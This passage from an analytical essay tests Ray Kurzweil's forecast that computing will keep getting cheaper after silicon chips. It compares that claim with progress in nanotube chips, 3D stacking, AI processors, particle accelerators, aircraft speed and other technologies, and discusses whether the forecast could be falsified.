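Nantero, a Massachusetts firm founded in 2001, probably had the best chance of fulfilling Kurzweil's 2007 prediction, though he did not name the maker. It built memory in which nanotubes store a bit by touching or staying apart. Nantero did not need to sort the tubes as strictly as a processor maker would, because each bit depends on whether current can cross the gap, and silicon transistors do the switching. By 2003 the company had a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions. Fujitsu licensed the technology in 2016 and planned to sell products by the end of 2018, but missed that date.

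In 2013, Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford University built the first computer made entirely from nanotube transistors. It had 178 transistors, each with 10 to 200 nanotubes. It handled one bit at a time and ran at 1,000 cycles per second, but it could switch between two programs, one that counted and one that sorted numbers. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors.

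Shulaker moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his group built RV16X-NANO in 2019. This 16-bit processor, whose first program printed a greeting, has more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. That is about half as many as Intel's first 16-bit processor had in 1978, and Apple was selling a phone chip in 2019 with about 600,000 times as many, 8.5 billion silicon transistors. The group's main advance was a design method that cut the nanotube purity needed from 99.999999% to 99.99%. Some combinations of logic gates tolerate a metallic tube much better than others, so the engineers used only the tolerant combinations.

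The closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's idea is a 2017 chip by Shulaker and his Stanford colleagues. Engineers make silicon transistors at temperatures that would ruin finished wiring underneath, so they can't easily build a second layer on top of the first. They can deposit nanotubes at much lower temperatures. The 2017 chip had more than two million nanotube transistors and a million memory cells, built in layers on top of ordinary silicon circuits. The top layer detected gases, and the layers below stored and processed the readings. The chip was three-dimensional and partly molecular, but it still included silicon and was a laboratory demonstration.

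Later work has moved toward commercial factories and AI. In 2020 researchers at Peking University reported dense, aligned arrays of purified nanotubes on a 10-centimetre wafer, and in 2024 a group there built a small AI processor with 3,000 nanotube transistors. In December 2025 Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two other universities reported a stacked chip that was about four times as fast as a comparable flat design. SkyWater, an American contract manufacturer, made it on its production line using a 90-nanometre process, which silicon manufacturers had introduced some twenty years earlier.

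Nanotubes also have new competition. In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 transistors made from sheets of molybdenum disulfide three atoms thick. Someone choosing a successor to silicon in 2001 probably would not have picked this material, because research on such sheets began only after scientists isolated single-layer graphene in 2004.

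### Why chipmakers turned to the third dimension

Heat limited flat chips before their features shrank to a few atoms, the point at which Kurzweil expected them to fail. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described how transistors could shrink without making chips hotter. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its size, the voltage and current also fall to 0.7 of their previous values. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses about half as much. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and the chip runs faster while giving off the same heat.

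This stopped working in the mid-2000s. According to Scientific American, transistors smaller than about 65 nanometres began to leak current even when switched off, and processors could not run much faster than four billion cycles per second without overheating. Designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. If the voltage and clock speed stay the same, each new transistor uses about 0.7 times as much power as the old one, so fitting twice as many into the same area produces 1.4 times the heat.

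In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel, and current leaks underneath. Chipmakers first addressed this by standing the channel up as a thin fin, as in Intel's 2012 chips, so that the gate covered three sides. The fin's sides also carry current, so a fin 50 nanometres tall and 6 wide has 106 nanometres of conducting width, although neighbouring fins may be only 30 nanometres apart. In the newest design, the channel consists of three or four stacked horizontal sheets of silicon, and the gate completely surrounds each one. Samsung began producing these gate-all-around transistors in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

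Kurzweil also expected "ever finer photolithography" to have run its course by 2019, but that year TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began printing chips in volume with extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the light it used before. The name of a chip generation no longer describes the size of anything on the chip, and even chips sold as "3 nanometre" have gates nearly 50 nanometres apart.

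### Stacked memory and stacked chips

Flash memory, which phones and solid-state drives use for storage, has been stacked much higher. A flash cell stores data as trapped electrons, and by the early 2010s flat cells had become so small that each bit depended on a few dozen electrons. Samsung began selling flash with 24 layers of cells in 2013. It reached 32 layers a year later, and the futurist Lifeboat Foundation hailed one of Samsung's drives as the solution to the end of Moore's law. SK Hynix began mass production of a 321-layer chip in late 2024. From 32 layers to 321 in ten years, the layer count doubled about every three years.

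Whether stacking makes computing cheaper depends on how the layers are made. Suppose a square centimetre of chip costs F before anyone adds a layer of components, that each layer costs c, and that each layer holds n components. With L layers,

cost per component = (F + L·c) / (L·n)

As L grows, the cost per component approaches c/n but never falls below it. If F and c are equal, a second layer cuts the cost by a quarter, and even a thousand layers can only halve it. Shrinking components had no such limit, because with each generation manufacturers could print about twice as many for not much more money.

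Extra layers add very little to the cost of flash memory because manufacturers form the cells in many layers together instead of printing each layer separately. They deposit hundreds of thin films, etch holes through a whole stack, and line the holes to form the cells. SK Hynix needed only three such deep etches for its 321-layer flash. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for processors. Each layer of processor transistors needs dozens of precise printing steps of its own, and its heat has to escape through the layers around it.

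High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside most AI processors, is a stack of separate memory chips. Copper connections run vertically through each chip, so data can travel over thousands of short paths instead of a few long ones. In September 2025, SK Hynix finished developing HBM4, the sixth generation, with stacks of 12 chips. Each chip in the stack costs about as much to make as an unstacked one, so stacking increases speed without lowering the cost per bit.

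Hybrid bonding joins two finished chips copper to copper, without solder. AMD used it in 2022 to put an extra memory chip on top of a desktop processor. The next step inside the transistor layer is to stack the two opposite transistors in a CMOS pair, which would put two layers of switches where there is now one. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all showed working examples in 2023, but production is unlikely before the 2030s.

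### Is stacked silicon the sixth paradigm?

Kurzweil has a reasonable claim to success with three-dimensional silicon chips. They are on his 2001 list, and he told Edge's readers that computing would enter the third dimension between 2012 and 2017. The first layered flash memory went on sale in 2013. The change was also much like the handover he describes, because flat cells were approaching a physical limit, makers had spent years preparing a vertical design, and storage kept getting cheaper after the switch. His 2005 book cited Matrix Semiconductor, which was already selling memory chips with stacked transistors when he wrote it.

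But flash stores data and does not calculate, so it can't appear on a chart of calculations per second. In processors, the change since 2012 has been in the transistor's shape. Transistors still switch by the field effect, and factories still make them from silicon by printing patterns with light. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called a paradigm shift a fundamental change in approach. His own example of a paradigm was shrinking transistors, and fins and surrounding gates are ways to keep doing that.

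Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a further reason to doubt that he meant stacked silicon by the sixth paradigm. Under the heading "The Bridge to 3-D Molecular Computing", he presented stacking with ordinary silicon methods as one of the intermediate steps toward that paradigm.

The gains from stacking transistors are also too small to meet Kurzweil's forecast of a ten-billionfold rise in price-performance between 2023 and 2049. Two or even ten layers would contribute a factor of two or ten at best. On this evidence, stacked silicon extends the fifth paradigm in processors, while layered flash comes closer to being a new paradigm, but only for storage.

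### Are AI processors the sixth paradigm?

Graphics processors and chips designed for neural networks are a better candidate for the new paradigm Kurzweil defined in *The Singularity*. Besides three dimensions, he expected computers to become massively parallel and to run "biologically inspired models" within fifteen or twenty years, that is, between 2016 and 2021. Neural networks are programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, and the chips that run them perform thousands of small multiplications at once. AI companies moved most of their work onto these chips during those years, so Kurzweil was right about both the parallelism and the date.

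The gains were large and owed little to smaller transistors. Google's first chip of this kind, the Tensor Processing Unit, went into its data centres in 2015. It had 65,536 multipliers that worked on 8-bit numbers, and Google's engineers measured it at 15 to 30 times the speed of the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day. It used a 28-nanometre process that was already several years old. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks over ten years. He credited a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to specialised instructions, 2 to skipping multiplications by zero and 2.5 to better manufacturing.

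IBM's Dharmendra Modha had drawn a similar lesson from TrueNorth, a chip that imitates brain tissue more closely. It has one million artificial neurons and 256 million connections. It could pick out pedestrians and cars in live video using about as much power as a laser pointer. Modha told Scientific American that his team had at first believed gains would require a new technology, but found that a new architecture gave "orders-of-magnitude gains". TrueNorth did not come to dominate the market. The brain has about 100 trillion connections by Kurzweil's count, so matching that number would take some 390,000 TrueNorth chips.

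There are several reasons to doubt that this is a new paradigm. AI processors are integrated circuits, made in the same factories as other chips. Kurzweil counted parallel processing as a design improvement within a paradigm. Most of the gains Dally lists also look like they can't continue for long. For example, engineers went from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and the format can't shrink below one bit.

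The speed-up also applies to only one kind of work. The Scientific American article describes the trend as Moore's law branching into several "Moore's laws", with different chips improving at different tasks. In the earlier paradigm shifts Kurzweil describes, the new technology took over all computing. Transistors ran payrolls as well as space launches, whereas a Tensor Processing Unit can't usefully run an operating system, and every server that contains AI chips also has an ordinary processor.

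Treating AI processors as the new technology that lifts computing above Kurzweil's curve would also count the same gain twice. His forecast from 2000 onward already included a hundredfold saving from neural-network calculations, and AI processors delivered roughly that saving.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) does not present AI processors as a successor either. He writes in the introduction that exponential growth will continue after transistors reach their physical limits "and are succeeded by new technologies", without naming one there. He uses the word "paradigm" for large neural networks, but he treats them as a result of cheaper computing. In his account, they were impractical for decades and took off in the mid-2010s, when hardware had become cheap enough.

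He also places AI hardware on the same curve as older computers. He compares a 1959 computer that could perform 100,000 operations per second with one of Google's A3 virtual machines of 2023, which he credits with 26 billion billion. That figure is several thousand times too high for a single A3 machine, which contains eight H100 processors, and fits a cluster of thousands of such machines. More importantly, the 1959 computer did general-purpose arithmetic, while the A3's rating counts the low-precision multiplications that neural networks use.

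### Did computing keep getting cheaper?

Price-performance kept growing. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling every sixteen months, faster than the twenty months his figures give for 1959 to 2005. But the formula he published in 2001 implied a gain of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023, twenty times more than he found, with the doubling time falling to eleven months by the end. His newer chart shows the best machine of each period, and some of its growth since 2005 probably comes from the switch to AI processors, which do simpler calculations, so the shortfall for general-purpose computing is likely larger. In 2001 he drew the growth as a curve that bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he described it as "a roughly straight line".

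## Do other technologies keep up their pace when one method replaces another?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil stated paradigm succession as a rule for technology in general, and he saw the same acceleration in technologies "ranging from electronic to biological". Researchers can therefore test the claim in other fields without relying on his list of computers.

### The envelope curves of the 1960s

Forecasters were using Kurzweil's reasoning more than thirty years before his essay. Robert Ayres, a physicist at the Hudson Institute think tank from 1962 to 1967, was a leading advocate of envelope-curve forecasting. A forecaster using this method picks a measure of performance, such as speed, draws a curve along the best values that any technology has reached over time, and extends it into the future without needing to know what the next technology will be.

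Garvett and Taneja (1974), in *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand*, reproduce Ayres's envelope curve for the speed of transport since 1800, which runs through trains, cars, propeller aircraft, jets and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets. They note that at the far end of the curve, one expert's judgment is as good as another's, though a theoretical maximum such as the speed of light can narrow the choice. The United States ran nuclear rocket engines on test stands but cancelled the programme in 1973, and no such rocket has flown.

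The French forecaster Hetman was less confident than Ayres. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisers, he listed the envelope curve among the standard techniques, but warned that projection has the serious limitation of assuming that past conditions will continue.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication had come true, but fewer than about half had in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computers and communication already showed in 1967. Extrapolation therefore worked well in the field that matters most to Kurzweil, but the weaker results elsewhere count against treating its success as a general law of technology.

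In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalled his earlier defence of envelope curves but wrote that he no longer took exponential economic growth until 2100 for granted. One reason was that the United States had made its greatest gains in converting fuel into useful work before 1970. He thought progress had slowed because engineers had used up the easiest options and because regulation protected established power companies. He named Kurzweil among the optimists and objected that they drew their examples from information technology, health and basic science, leaving out food, housing and transport. His own forecast that US growth might soon stop altogether was too gloomy, as growth resumed after the recession of 2008–09.

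### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators smash high-energy protons or electrons into a target, and physicists need higher energies to discover heavier particles. In 1954, M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotrons with Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, published a logarithmic chart of the highest energy that accelerators had reached over the years. It had risen tenfold about every six years, or doubled about every 1.8 years. Physicists have updated this "Livingston plot" ever since.

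Accelerator builders changed methods several times, usually because the old one had reached a limit they understood. In a cyclotron, particles spiral outwards inside a magnet and get a push from an alternating voltage twice per turn. Near the speed of light, they take longer to complete each turn and fall out of step with the voltage. The synchrocyclotron fixed this by making the voltage alternate more slowly to match the particles, but its magnet had to cover the whole spiral, so it became very heavy as energies rose. In a synchrotron, the magnetic field strengthens as the particles gain energy, so they stay on one circle and a narrow ring of magnets is enough.

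In 1952 Livingston and two colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed strong focusing, which squeezes the beam so that the magnets can be much smaller. Brookhaven's 1960 synchrotron had five times the energy of Berkeley's Bevatron and used less than half as much iron.

Colliders replaced the stationary target with a second beam. When a proton hits another at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, but when two equal beams meet head-on, all of their energy is available to make new particles. To compare the two designs, physicists calculate the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a proton at rest. For a collision energy of E GeV (billions of electronvolts), this is about E²/1.88 GeV.

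| Year | Machine | Method | Equivalent single-beam energy (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Lawrence and Livingston's cyclotron | Cyclotron | 0.0012 |
| 1949 | Berkeley 184-inch | Synchrocyclotron | 0.35 |
| 1954 | Bevatron, Berkeley | Synchrotron | 6.2 |
| 1960 | Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, Brookhaven | Synchrotron with strong focusing | 33 |
| 1971 | Intersecting Storage Rings, CERN | Collider | 2,000 |
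| 1987 | Tevatron, Fermilab | Collider with superconducting magnets | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider, CERN | Collider with superconducting magnets | 99 million |

Equivalent energy doubled every 1.9 years from 1932 to 1960, every 1.7 years from 1960 to 1987, and every 6 years from 1987 to 2022. The collision energy itself doubled every 3.5 years from 1960 to 1987 and every 12 years afterwards.

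Until 1987, particle accelerators fitted Kurzweil's claim at least as well as computers did. If superconducting magnets count as an improvement to the collider, a physicist that year could have listed five methods and four successful handovers, the same numbers as in Kurzweil's list. Laplace's rule would have given the next handover an 83% chance of success.

Particle accelerators have not yet moved to their next method. In a ring, a proton's energy in GeV is about 0.3 times the strength of the magnets in teslas times the radius of the bend in metres. The Tevatron's magnets reached about 4 teslas and the Large Hadron Collider's reach about 8, so stronger magnets only doubled the energy. Most of the remaining gain came from making the ring 27 kilometres around instead of 6.

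Larger rings cost more. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas designed for collisions of 40,000 GeV. The government had already spent about $2 billion, and the estimated total had risen above $10 billion. If the ring had opened around 2000 as planned, collision energies would have kept growing at the old rate. CERN now proposes a 91-kilometre ring whose first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, but proton collisions would not begin until the 2070s.

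Physicists also have a candidate for a new method. A laser pulse fired through ionised gas leaves behind a wave of electric charge, which can accelerate electrons to high energy. In 2018 a Berkeley team accelerated electrons to 7.8 GeV within 20 centimetres; an ordinary accelerator would need hundreds of metres to do this. Theorists proposed the idea in 1979, but no one has built a collider that uses it. As with nanotube transistors, a successor that works in the laboratory has not been enough to maintain the pace.

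### Aircraft speed

Aircraft speed grew more slowly than accelerator energy but flattened more abruptly. In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, Cockburn, who worked at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, wrote that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for over 50 years. Cockburn thought the causes of that growth had changed and that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction.

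*Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* reports that propeller airliners went from cruising at about 100 knots to about 300 over 20 years, and that jets cruised at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s and most of the fleet at about 500 in the late 1990s. Speed doubled in less than 13 years at the propeller-era rate, but would take about 260 years to double at the rate of the following four decades.

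Many engineers expected another jump. In 1962 the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg predicted in *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic. In 1967 the engineer Clauser complained in *Conservatives* that his colleagues always imagined a natural barrier ahead that would flatten the curve of progress. That same year the American X-15 rocket plane set a speed record for crewed powered aircraft, about 4,500 miles per hour, that still stands.

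Garvett and Taneja also reproduce a forecast, based on work by R. C. Lenz, that does include a ceiling. It puts the natural limit for aircraft at 17,400 miles per hour, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, and fits an S-curve to past speeds:

speed = 17,400 / (1 + 140·e^(−0.652x))

where x is the number of decades since 1920. The formula gives about 2,700 miles per hour for 1970, 9,900 for 2000 and 14,400 for 2020. The fastest American fighter in service in 2000 could fly at about 1,650. Choosing an S-curve over an exponential did not rescue the forecast, because real aircraft stopped getting faster long before they came near the chosen ceiling.

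One successor to the subsonic jet, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner Concorde, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 on an Atlantic crossing but carried about a quarter as many people, and only 14 entered airline service. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

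Airliners improved in other ways, and the fuel they burned per seat fell by more than half. The answer therefore depends on the measure, because an envelope of speed flattened around 1960, while one of cost per passenger would have kept improving.

### Storage, communications and energy

Information technology gives Kurzweil his best support outside processors. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compared more than a century of progress in energy technology with their earlier results for information technology. Measures of storing, moving and processing information had improved by 19% to 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 to 4 years. Energy technologies had improved by 3% to 13% a year, doubling about every 6 to 23 years. In both fields, they found that progress continued exponentially, without breaks when one technology displaced another and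 with no clear sign of saturation.

This seems to contradict Ayres, who saw energy technology slowing after 1970, but the two studies measured different things. An engine's efficiency can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to flatten. Koh and Magee used measures such as power per unit of weight, which have no such fixed limit.

Progress in transatlantic cables sped up when optical fibre replaced copper. The first telephone cable, in 1956, carried 36 calls at once. The last copper one, in 1983, carried about 4,000, so capacity had doubled about every four years. The first optical-fibre cable, in 1988, carried 560 million bits per second. By 2018 a cable called MAREA could carry 160 trillion, a doubling every 1.7 years. Amitié, which opened in 2023, has a capacity of about 400 trillion, so the doubling time since 2018 is back to about four years. Each fibre is now close to its theoretical capacity,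 and builders mainly increase the total by putting more fibres in a cable, much as chipmakers stack more layers on a chip.

Progress in computer storage has also slowed at times. Around 2000, the amount of data that fitted on one disk platter doubled about every year. Seagate, an American disk maker, reached one terabyte per platter in 2011 and three in 2024, a doubling time of about eight years. The company had worked for over twenty years on the technique behind the three-terabyte platters, in which a laser heats each spot before the disk writes to it. Meanwhile, flash memory replaced disks for many uses, so buyers did not have to wait for the new disks.

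Fields that keep up a fast pace are also a minority. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) estimated from patents that more than 80% of 1,757 areas of technology improve by less than 25% a year. At 25% a year, performance doubles in about three years. Kurzweil's law holds that technological evolution in general accelerates, but his strongest evidence comes from a group of exceptionally fast technologies.

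### Do new technologies follow one S-curve and overtake the old?

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve account of how one technology replaces another. In that account, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up better. They tracked 14 technologies in four markets: computer storage, display screens, desktop printers and data transfer.

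Their results contradicted that picture. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, so a single S-curve described it poorly. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. When they never crossed, the newcomer may have been ahead from the start or may never have caught up, so the finding does not give a failure rate for successors. The sample also left out technologies that never reached the market, such as the Josephson computer.

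This weakens Kurzweil's explanation, that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit, more than it weakens the overall trend he describes. The best performance in a market can keep rising even when individual technologies improve in irregular steps. But if a technology can stand still for years and then jump ahead, a plateau is weak evidence that it has reached its limit, and expecting a replacement at that point would often be premature.

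### Is the envelope itself an S-curve?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves for business forecasting, argues that Kurzweil's envelope must also flatten because all natural growth follows an S-curve. His examples are world population, the total amount of oil extracted in the United States and Moore's law itself. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) summarises Modis's 2006 essay, *The Singularity Myth*.

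Lahoz-Beltra estimates that computing will reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045 if the exponential trend continues. From there, speed could double only about four more times before Modis's curve levels off at 10²⁵, but at least 87 more times on Kurzweil's projection, which goes to 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

Despite this gap, the two forecasts are almost the same until 2045. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10²⁵ that matches the exponential in its early years is only 6% below it in 2045, so today's data can't show where the ceiling is. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

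One of Modis's own examples is now evidence against him. US crude oil production fell by almost half between 1970 and 2008, as expected if extraction was following an S-curve towards its ceiling. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to reach oil in shale. By 2018 production was above the 1970 peak, and it has since risen to about 13 million barrels a day. The new method raised the ceiling, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. Population is a better example for Modis because its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

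Kurzweil replies in *The Singularity Is Near* that the physical limit on computing is very far away. He relies on a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its energy went into computing. That answers the claim that physics forbids much further growth, but computing will reach other limits first.

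Heat is one physical limit on computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Kurzweil forecast that by about 2049, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation erased just one bit, the machine would draw at least 570 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost more than the machine itself within 18 hours. Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, but no commercial computer works that way. His forecast for 2049 therefore depends on a further change of technology, and his argument that the physical limits are distant doesn't show that this change will happen.

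### Why some fields slowed and others did not

The difference depends more on whether buyers will pay enough to cover the cost of the next step than on how close a technology is to a physical limit. Airliner speeds levelled off at about one-thirtieth of orbital speed, and no law of nature prevents a collider ring larger than CERN's. A chip factory can cost over $20 billion, twice the estimate that helped get the Texas collider cancelled, but it makes chips for millions of customers, while the collider would have had one main buyer, the US government. Hospitals and factories use tens of thousands of small accelerators, but they need only low energies, so their purchases don't pay for record-breaking machines.

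Demand can also weaken as performance improves. On a flight of 3,000 nautical miles, going from 125 to 250 knots saves 12 hours. The next doubling saves 6 hours and the one after that 3, while the time spent getting to the airport stays the same. Performance can therefore stop improving even when engineers know how to improve it further. A Hudson Institute text makes the same argument about world population and output, predicting that both will level off mainly because of people's choices about family size and work, with shortages playing little part. In computing, demand has so far kept growing, because cheaper calculations have repeatedly created new uses.

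Koh and Magee give a technical reason why information technologies have improved faster than energy technologies. Energy technologies face losses and limits on efficiency, while designers can divide information systems into parts and improve each one separately. Engineers have also been able to store a bit with fewer and fewer electrons, while aircraft still have to lift passengers of the same weight. The limit that flat flash cells reached suggests that this advantage is also running out.

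## Could any evidence prove the claim false?

A physicist who forecast in 1987 that accelerator energies would keep doubling every 1.7 years was wrong, and anyone can confirm this by adding the Large Hadron Collider to the Livingston plot. Critics of Kurzweil doubt that his forecast could be proved wrong so clearly. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that they dismiss claims about the Singularity as empirically unsound, "if not pseudo-scientific". He adds that his own group's study of the dispute had produced little by 2009 because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking.

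### Falsifiability, laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out something people could observe. One black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans would refute the claim that a black swan exists somewhere. A forecast without a date is like the second claim. If someone predicts that a new technology will one day replace the chip, fifty years without a replacement would not refute the prediction.

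In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, in any place and at any time. A trend describes what has happened in one place over one period, such as the growth of a country's population. It can last for centuries and then reverse within ten years, because it depends on conditions that may change. Popper accepted that people can explain and extrapolate trends if they name those conditions and ask what would end them. He objected to treating a trend as a law, which he thought was the central mistake of historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism.

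Kurzweil stated paradigm succession as a law. In his 2001 essay, a paradigm provides exponential growth until it "exhausts its potential", and then a paradigm shift occurs. Evidence could prove this false only if engineers can tell that a method is exhausted without checking whether a successor has arrived. Otherwise he could say that any chip still improving isn't exhausted and that any stalled chip has a successor on the way. He gave an independent sign of exhaustion for the integrated circuit, transistor features a few atoms wide, but the essay names no limit for relays.

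Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge scientifically, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This is a good reason not to name the sixth paradigm in advance, but a weaker objection to forecasting the price of calculation, since someone can expect a price to fall without knowing what will make it fall.

### Four claims that can fail separately

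Kurzweil's forecast that growth will outlast the chip combines several claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

| Claim | What would refute it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some successor to the integrated circuit will appear | Nothing, unless the claim has a deadline | Untested, because silicon chips are still improving |
| It will arrive without a slowdown | Several years of much slower growth in price-performance around the change | Untested for the change itself, though some kinds of computing have already slowed |
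| Price-performance will follow the rate stated in 2001 | Processors that offer many times less speed per dollar than the formula gives | Refuted |
| The successor will be three-dimensional and molecular, by about 2020 | Silicon processors still in the lead after that date | Refuted |

No nanotube processor has ever gone on sale, so the claim about molecular computing is the easiest to judge. The claim that some successor will appear is the hardest, because Kurzweil tied it to the end of Moore's law, which chipmakers keep postponing.

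Whether growth has slowed depends on the measure. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook on computer design, estimate that the speed of a single processor on ordinary programs doubled every 1.5 years from the mid-1980s to about 2003. The doubling time then lengthened to 3.5 years, to 6 years after about 2011, and to roughly 20 years after 2015. By that measure growth has nearly stopped. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip over the same period, which price-performance takes into account. On Kurzweil's own chart, growth has been slightly faster since 2005 than before.

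In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Kurzweil also admits his curves have hit occasional snags, such as the Great Depression and the Second World War. Kurzweil has not said how long a snag can last before it refutes his claim. Nordhaus's figures suggest that a refutation would take a bigger slowdown than the one in the decade after 1975, when the price of computing took 3.2 years to halve, about twice as long as in the decades just after the war. Otherwise, the claim was already false when Kurzweil made it.

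### Twenty candidates

The best evidence that the forecast is compatible with any result comes from *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). There Kurzweil said that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to replace Moore's law, with nanotubes his favourite, and that one could not necessarily anticipate which would prevail. If the success of any of them would confirm the forecast, the failure of nanotubes is only weak evidence against it. Fisher and Severini describe a similar position in a 1983 article by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity. Vinge thought that the process that would bring about the Singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

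We can be sure that somebody will win a tennis tournament without knowing who, because a tournament has to produce a winner, but research into new kinds of computer doesn't have to produce a successful replacement for existing chips. Kurzweil told the symposium that there was invariably one paradigm with the best fit to the problem of continuing the growth. One candidate will always fit best, but even the best of twenty may be worse than the chip it is supposed to replace.

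### From a curve to a straight line

In 2001 Kurzweil reported a curve that bent upward even on a logarithmic chart. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he called the same growth "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph".

In the interview, he put the two ends of the line at 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. That is about 54 doublings, or one every year and a half. He also described the total as a 75-quadrillionfold increase, although his two figures give 19 quadrillion. The change of shape greatly changes the forecast. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion human brains by about 2049. If growth continues along the straight line from his latest figure, that will happen in the mid-2080s.

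He had good reason, based on the data, to drop the curve. If price-performance had kept growing at the rate his formula gives for 2000, $1,000 would have bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2023. His latest figure is a tenth of that. So growth did not accelerate after 2000, and it was slower than he thought at the time.

But Kurzweil did not present the change as a correction. He told Science Friday that he had used the chart for most of his predictions, and that the straight line explained why he had been right. He had expected about a trillion calculations per second by 2029, apparently per dollar, and said "we're right on that track". The 2001 formula gives more than a thousand times as much for that year. He also kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He might defend that date by arguing that machines need less computing than he once thought, but then neither a slower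 nor a faster curve would count against the date.

### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that when the number of transistors on a chip doubled, the circuits also ran twice as fast, because electrons had less distance to travel. He concluded that computing power quadrupled every two years. In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, he again cited rising clock speeds as evidence for his argument.

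Clock speeds had risen quickly. Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1993, and its fastest chip in mid-2003 ran at 3,200. The company reached 3,800 megahertz in November 2004, just after cancelling a 4,000-megahertz version, and then speeds stalled because of heat. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach about 6,200 megahertz for short periods. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years, it would have been near four million megahertz.

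Without the gain in clock speed, Kurzweil's quadrupling every two years becomes a doubling, which probably accounts for much of the shortfall since 2001. He had already named price-performance as the proper measure, so he was not changing the test when he went on claiming that computing was getting exponentially cheaper. Clock speed was only one contribution to price-performance, and he never claimed that each contribution would keep growing.

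### What the formula gives for 2026

Evidence could refute Kurzweil's forecast because his formula gives a definite value for every year and his essay lists dated milestones. He expected one cent to buy the capacity of one human brain around 2037 and that of ten billion brains around 2059. He also predicted that supercomputers would match a brain by 2010.

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast came close. He expected a machine to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for the brain, by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 was the first to exceed that speed on the standard test, in 2013. He also expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10¹⁵ by 2005, but it reached only a little over a quarter of that speed that year.

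For 2026, the formula he fitted to his 49 machines gives

10^(6.00 × 3.4^1.26 − 11.00) = 10^17.04

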